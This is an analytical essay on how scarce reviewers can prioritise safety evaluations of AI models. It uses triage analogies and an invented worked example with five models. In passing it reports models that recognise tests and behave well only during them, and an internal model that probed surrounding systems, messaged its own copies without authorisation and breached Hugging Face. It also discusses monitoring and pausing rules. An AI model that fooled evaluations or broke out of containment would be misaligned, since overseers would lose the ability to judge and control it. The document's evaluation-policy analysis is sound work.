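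A hypothetical example shows how evaluation awareness affects sorting. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a dangerous tendency. A quick test catches 24 of them and wrongly flags seven of the 70 others. It passes 69 models, of which six, or 9%, are dangerous. Now suppose that half of the 24 recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then passes 81 models, of which 18, or 22%, are dangerous. Without any test the figure would be 30%, so a pass is now only weak evidence that a model is safe, though a failure is still almost as strong a sign of danger as before.

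A quick behavioural test can therefore justify moving a model up the queue but hardly ever moving it down. If evaluators must put some models at the back, they should rely on facts that a model can't change by behaving well, such as the tools it can use, how many people use it and whether its developer lets it do research unsupervised. These are crude proxies. A slower test can be fooled too, but it at least gives researchers time to do what the institute did and change one detail at a time to see what affects the model's behaviour.

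### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, draws a more radical conclusion from the Hugging Face breach. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He thinks a capable model with the wrong goals will do harm while its developer is still training it or testing it internally. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training as well as just before release.

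OpenAI's investigation supports him in two ways. The company reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between copies became more frequent as training went on. Testers who checked at intervals could have seen that rise. OpenAI also found that its normal product set-up can reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the public gets a better-guarded version than the one the company tests on its own network.

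Still, Hobbhahn overstates the point. A stranger who wants help with a biological weapon first needs access to a model, usually through its release. So release remains an important barrier to misuse, even if it is no longer a barrier to misconduct by the model itself. Only one of the three July incidents clearly stemmed from training. Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for nine months, and METR had assessed Mythos 5 in June.

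The proposal resembles Larrey's decision to move surgeons to the front, where most of the documented gain came from arriving earlier. But Larrey's surgeons reached men who were already wounded, whereas a tester who arrives halfway through training examines a model whose flaws may not have developed yet. A clean result in May is weak evidence about the same model in July, so the tester has to keep coming back. Earlier testing therefore makes the shortage of reviewers worse, at least at first. If a developer trains four models at once and outsiders check each one weekly for ten weeks, they must do 40 checks, while the usual approach would require two reviews if the developer released two of the four.

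Automatic monitoring can do some of this work. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In the most severe cases, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts severity first and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. However, frequent false alarms would be expensive, and staff who have stopped several expensive runs for nothing may start dismissing alarms.

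A pause sets a developer back even when there is good reason for it. After the incident, OpenAI paused a type of training on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. A developer that expects its competitors to carry on will be reluctant to invite people who might recommend a pause.

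More testing also means more opportunities for an incident, since a model in training may not yet have the safeguards of the finished product. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that none of them removes the basic difficulty of containing something much more intelligent than the people trying to contain it.

Being inside the company doesn't guarantee a full view either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices after the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the missed warnings in May, which matter most for judging whether earlier review would have helped.

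METR has proposed sorting incidents as well as models. The Decoder reports that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. This would direct scarce investigators to misconduct that has already occurred and make them less dependent on a model's good behaviour in a test. But companies can only rank incidents that someone has noticed. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip and about seven months to find the incident from January.

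## A worked example with five models and 200 hours of review

How much the choice of triage rule matters for AI review depends on numbers that nobody has yet collected. An invented example can at least show how large the difference could be and which guesses it depends on. It uses this formula for the expected benefit of reviewing a model:

benefit = p × d × a × H

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that a review finds the flaw if there is one, a is the chance that somebody acts on the finding, and H is the harm that acting on it would prevent. H is in points. A point could stand for a million dollars of damage or some number of injuries, as long as it means the same for every model.

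Suppose a team of evaluators has 200 hours during a release wave, and five models are waiting. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | p | d | a | H | Hours | Benefit | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new flagship | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 0.150 |
| B, open weights already public | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1,200 | 150 | 10.8 | 0.072 |
| C, small and widely used | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 300 | 50 | 13.44 | 0.269 |
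| D, internal only | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 600 | 100 | 25.2 | 0.252 |
| E, minor update | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 300 | 50 | 4.32 | 0.086 |

For A, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30. B is the most likely to have a flaw and could do the most harm, but its developer cannot repair copies already downloaded, so *a* is only 0.1. D will never be released, though the July incidents showed that such a model can still harm outsiders. Reviewing all five would take 550 hours.

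### What each rule would choose

We assume the team does only complete reviews and skips any that would take longer than the time left. E arrived first and B second.

| Rule | Models reviewed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | E, B | 15.12 |
| Severity first (highest p × H) | B, C | 24.24 |
| Largest single benefit | A | 30 |
| Benefit per hour | C, D, E | 42.96 |

Under the severity-first rule, B comes first with a p × H of 180, ahead of A with 100 and D with 72. B takes 150 of the 200 hours and yields 10.8 points. Neither A nor D fits in the remaining 50 hours, so the team moves on to C. A team that ranks by the largest single benefit avoids B but spends all its time on A. The benefit-per-hour rule yields nearly three times as much as the order of arrival, and no other combination of whole reviews that fits into 200 hours yields more.

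B resembles a casualty in the expectant category because its problems are serious and the team can do little about them. The comparison holds only while *a* stays low. If the companies that host copies of B agreed to withdraw them or add filters, B could become one of the best models to review.

The severity-first and benefit-per-hour rules give different results here only because B's a is low. If a were 0.7 for every model, perhaps because a regulator could enforce any finding, both rules would choose B and C, for a benefit of 87.36.

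Evidence from workplace safety also suggests that the two rules can give similar results. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some of its inspections at random, and Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* to measure the effect of an inspection. On average, each one led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the researchers predicted the largest reduction. But it could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries, which is a severity-first rule. One likely reason is that OSHA's inspectors have legal powers wherever they go, so *a* probably varies less between workplaces than between AI developers.

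Both methods relied on predictions of current conditions. OSHA usually goes by past injury records. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same three researchers, points out that these records may not show which workplaces are most hazardous today. Evaluators would make a similar mistake if they ranked a new model by its predecessor's behavior.

### How far the guesses can be off

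The harm figure for A is the hardest number in the table to defend, since nobody has seen what a new flagship will do. If H for A were 2,000 instead of 1,000, reviewing A alone would yield 60 points, and A would come first under the benefit-per-hour rule too.

If H for A were 1,500, reviewing A alone would yield 45 points, slightly more than C, D and E together. But A's benefit per hour would be only 0.225, so a team working down the list would start with C and D, find that A no longer fitted, and finish with E. A team following the benefit-per-hour rule would make this mistake whenever H for A is between 1,432 and 1,792, and the loss can approach 10.8 points.

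The problem arises because the team can't split a review. The team can avoid the loss by comparing every combination of reviews that fits in the 200 hours instead of working down a list. Five models give 32 combinations, and twenty would give about a million, which a computer can still check quickly.

Other guesses can also change the best choice:

| Guess | Value in the example | Best choice changes if it is | New best choice |
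|---|---|---|---|
| H for A | 1,000 | above 1,432 | A |
| a for B | 0.1 | above 0.27 | B and C |
| d for D | 0.5 | below 0.24 | A |

Errors also multiply, so an evaluator who overestimates all four numbers for one model by 25% will overestimate its benefit by 144%. If the evaluator makes the same mistake for every model, the ranking stays the same. The harmful errors are those that affect some models more than others, which enthusiasm about a new flagship could easily cause.

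An estimate of H could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten, far more than it takes to move A to the top. The formula is therefore better at identifying poor choices than at deciding between close ones. Putting B first is probably a poor choice, because the true value of a would have to be nearly three times the estimate to justify it. Choosing between A and the group of C, D and E is much closer to a judgement call.

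### Measuring the chance of finding a flaw

Evaluators can do more to measure d than any of the other three numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a fixed set of test prompts would miss a harmful response that a model gives once in 1,000 prompts. By these figures, d would be about 0.41 with 520 prompts, 0.88 with 2,100 and 0.99 with 5,000. The calculation assumes independent prompts, but real test sets contain many variations on the same few templates, so their true d is lower.

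For red-teaming, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model that testers already know has the dangerous ability. If red-teamers find the ability in nine out of ten such models, their measured d is 0.9. Kaur says developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. Red-teamers should also try their methods on models with acceptable risk. If they succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt to break a new model is as reassuring as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts, again for a flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers. If they succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts are less reassuring than that.

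A model that recognises tests can make any such measurement too optimistic. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that may be misaligned and must pass 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random in 1% of cases, its chance of passing every test would be less than 1 in 20,000, so d would be almost 1. If it could always tell a test from real use, it would pass them all and d would be zero. They offer such examples as basic illustrations, but this one shows how much d can depend on what is assumed about the assistant's behaviour.

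Halving d for D from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the benefit of reviewing C, D and E to 30.36, almost the same as A's 30. If A recognised tests as well as D does, its benefit would halve too, and the original choice would again be clearly best.

### When a quick screening pays

The team could first screen each model for ten hours to improve its guesses. That would take 50 of the 200 hours and leave enough time for C and D but not E, so the benefit would fall by 4.32 points to 38.64. Screening is worthwhile only if it improves the choice by more than those 4.32 points.

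Screening can help only so much, because the 150 hours left are too few for a full review of A, even if A looks very dangerous. If screening identified with certainty which models had a serious flaw, though not what the flaw was, the team could skip the sound models. Occasionally, B would be the only flawed model it had time to review. The average benefit would rise to about 51.5, or 20% more than without screening. A useless screening would lower the average to 38.64, so a real one has to close about a third of the gap between useless and perfect just to match the result without screening.

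A shorter screening would not necessarily let the team complete more reviews. The reviews of C, D and E fill all 200 hours, so even one hour of screening would leave too little time to review E. If the team screens at all, it may as well use the full 50 hours.

*Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2017) examines the same trade-off for a lone medic who must both sort and treat the wounded. Every minute of sorting delays everyone's treatment. The paper finds that sorting is worthwhile when many patients are waiting but not when there are few. In its illustration, the medic should start by sorting if there are at least four patients, and should treat any urgent case they find before sorting anyone else.

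Sun and colleagues consider it short-sighted for a tired medic facing a crowd to skip sorting to save time, because an urgent patient in a long queue may wait a very long time if patients are picked at random. The same reasoning suggests that evaluators should screen models during a release wave and skip screening in a quiet month. However, the medic in their model eventually treats everyone, whereas the evaluators run out of hours, so time spent screening can leave some model with no review at all.

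### Partial reviews

So far, the example has assumed that the team must finish every review it starts. A real team could stop early, and it usually finds more in the first hours of a review than in the last. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a model in which better testing brings diminishing returns. In one of its illustrations, making tests four times as sensitive cuts the average delay in noticing that AI has crossed a danger threshold by a factor of three, from 1.5 steps of progress to 0.5.

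Their detection curve has the form 1 − e^(−kx), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and x is the range of dangers they cover. If x stands for hours instead, the curve can describe a partial review. A's full review takes 200 hours and has a d of 0.5, so on this curve 50 hours would give a d of about 0.16 and a benefit of 9.5 points, more than twice the benefit of a full review of E. A team that reviewed C and D fully and spent its last 50 hours on A would gain 48.2 points in total, compared with 42.96 under the best plan with only full reviews.

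This advantage depends on getting useful results from the first hour. If evaluators needed 40 hours to set up A's tests, only ten of the 50 would produce results, and the benefit would fall to about 2.5 points. They would then do better to review E. Developers could help by giving evaluators time to set up before the review starts.

A partial review also shouldn't include only the easy tests. In another illustration, Bova and colleagues almost remove the tests for the more severe dangers, and the chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold rises from just under 10% to about 40%. Evaluators with a quarter of the usual time should keep some of the hardest tests and shorten the rest. A tool such as AISI's optstop can help, and it records the reason for every early stop so that others can check what the team left out.

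### Related models and the cost of waiting

The formula treats each model separately, but related models often share flaws. Suppose A is a public version of D, and a review of D would also provide a third of the benefit of reviewing A. Reviewing D would then be worth 35.2 points instead of 25.2, and a later review of A would add only 20. Evaluators can account for this overlap by recalculating the remaining benefits after each choice.

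A similar problem arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) models the choice of which participants to audit, with each further audit adding less than the one before. Under the standard assumptions, always choosing the most valuable remaining audit achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. That guarantee applies when every audit takes the same time, so evaluators whose reviews differ in length should still compare combinations of reviews.

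Waiting can also reduce the benefit of a review. If staff already use a model, its developer may be unable to undo harm that happens before the evaluators arrive. Developers may become less willing to listen as a release approaches. Bova and colleagues warn that, close to a deadline, people tend to dismiss early signs of danger as false alarms, which lowers *a* in the formula.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) describes an emergency medicine system that calculated how much waiting would reduce each patient's chance of survival, using trauma experts' estimates for each kind of injury. The chance of survival did not fall at a steady rate, so an hour's delay could matter much more for one patient than for another. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* criticises START, the standard American triage method, because its fixed order does not explicitly account for changes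 in survival chances over time or for limited resources.

If the losses are steady, a simple rule from job scheduling theory is to divide each case's loss per day of waiting by the time it takes to treat, and start with the highest result. Suppose the team works 40 hours a week, and the reviews of D and C lose four points and one point, respectively, for each week they wait. Starting with C would delay D by 1.25 weeks and lose five points, while starting with D would delay C by 2.5 weeks and lose 2.5 points. D should therefore go first, even though C has the higher benefit per hour.

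This rule doesn't suit a model with a fixed release date, because its review may lose much of its value as soon as the model is released. Evaluators need two estimates of a, one for before the release and one for after. They should then check which order of review gets the most important findings to developers in time.

### Developers who adapt to the ranking

The hardest problem is that a published formula gives developers a way to avoid review. Suppose D's developer says it will probably ignore the findings, which lowers a from 0.7 to 0.3. The benefit of reviewing D drops to 10.8 points, and C, D and E together yield 28.56, less than A's 30. A team that compared all combinations would then review A and not D. D's developer could also prolong the review by providing a slow connection, which would lower the benefit per hour.

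Evaluators can make this harder by estimating *a* from what a developer did with earlier findings rather than from its promises. They can also choose some reviews at random, so that no developer can be sure it will be skipped.

Random selection works better when developers don't know in advance which models will be reviewed. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports on its own performance 12 times and an auditor that checks four of the reports at random. When the company knew which four, it reported honestly in those and exaggerated in the others, and the auditor never caught it in 30 runs. When the auditor kept the choice secret, in every run it caught both a company that always exaggerated and one that tried to guess the schedule, on average by about the third report. The simulated companies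 followed simple scripts, and a cleverer one might have done better. Still, evaluators have good reason to publish the odds of a random review but keep the selected models secret until the review begins.

Repeated audits can find most faults even when each audit has only a modest chance of finding them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those he checks. The chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit (0.8 × 8 ÷ 20) and 69% over three. The book recommends improving detection or targeting rather than auditing more. But in this formula, doubling the number of controls checked helps exactly as much as doubling the detection rate, so the better investment depends on which is cheaper.

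Random reviews also show whether the ranking is any good. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested this by simulating audits of 600 US tax returns a year, using data from 2006 to 2014. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but estimates of average underpayment among all taxpayers were off by 16.4%. When about 10% of the audits were random, the estimates were off by 6.1% and the audits recovered $41.3 million, a difference in revenue small enough to be due to chance. Purely random audits recovered $12.7 million.

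Another method in the study gave every return some chance of an audit but favoured those with higher predicted underpayment. It recovered about as much money and removed nearly all the systematic error, although individual estimates varied much more. Evaluators have far fewer models than the tax authority has returns, so their estimates would be rough for years.

The team could review C and D, then give its last 50 hours to A, B or E at random. On the same curve, those three reviews would yield 9.5, 4.7 and 4.3 points, or 6.2 on average. Compared with always choosing A, the team would lose 3.3 points, or 7% of its total. But it would learn something about models that its formula would otherwise never select, and every developer in the queue would have at least a one-in-three chance of a review.
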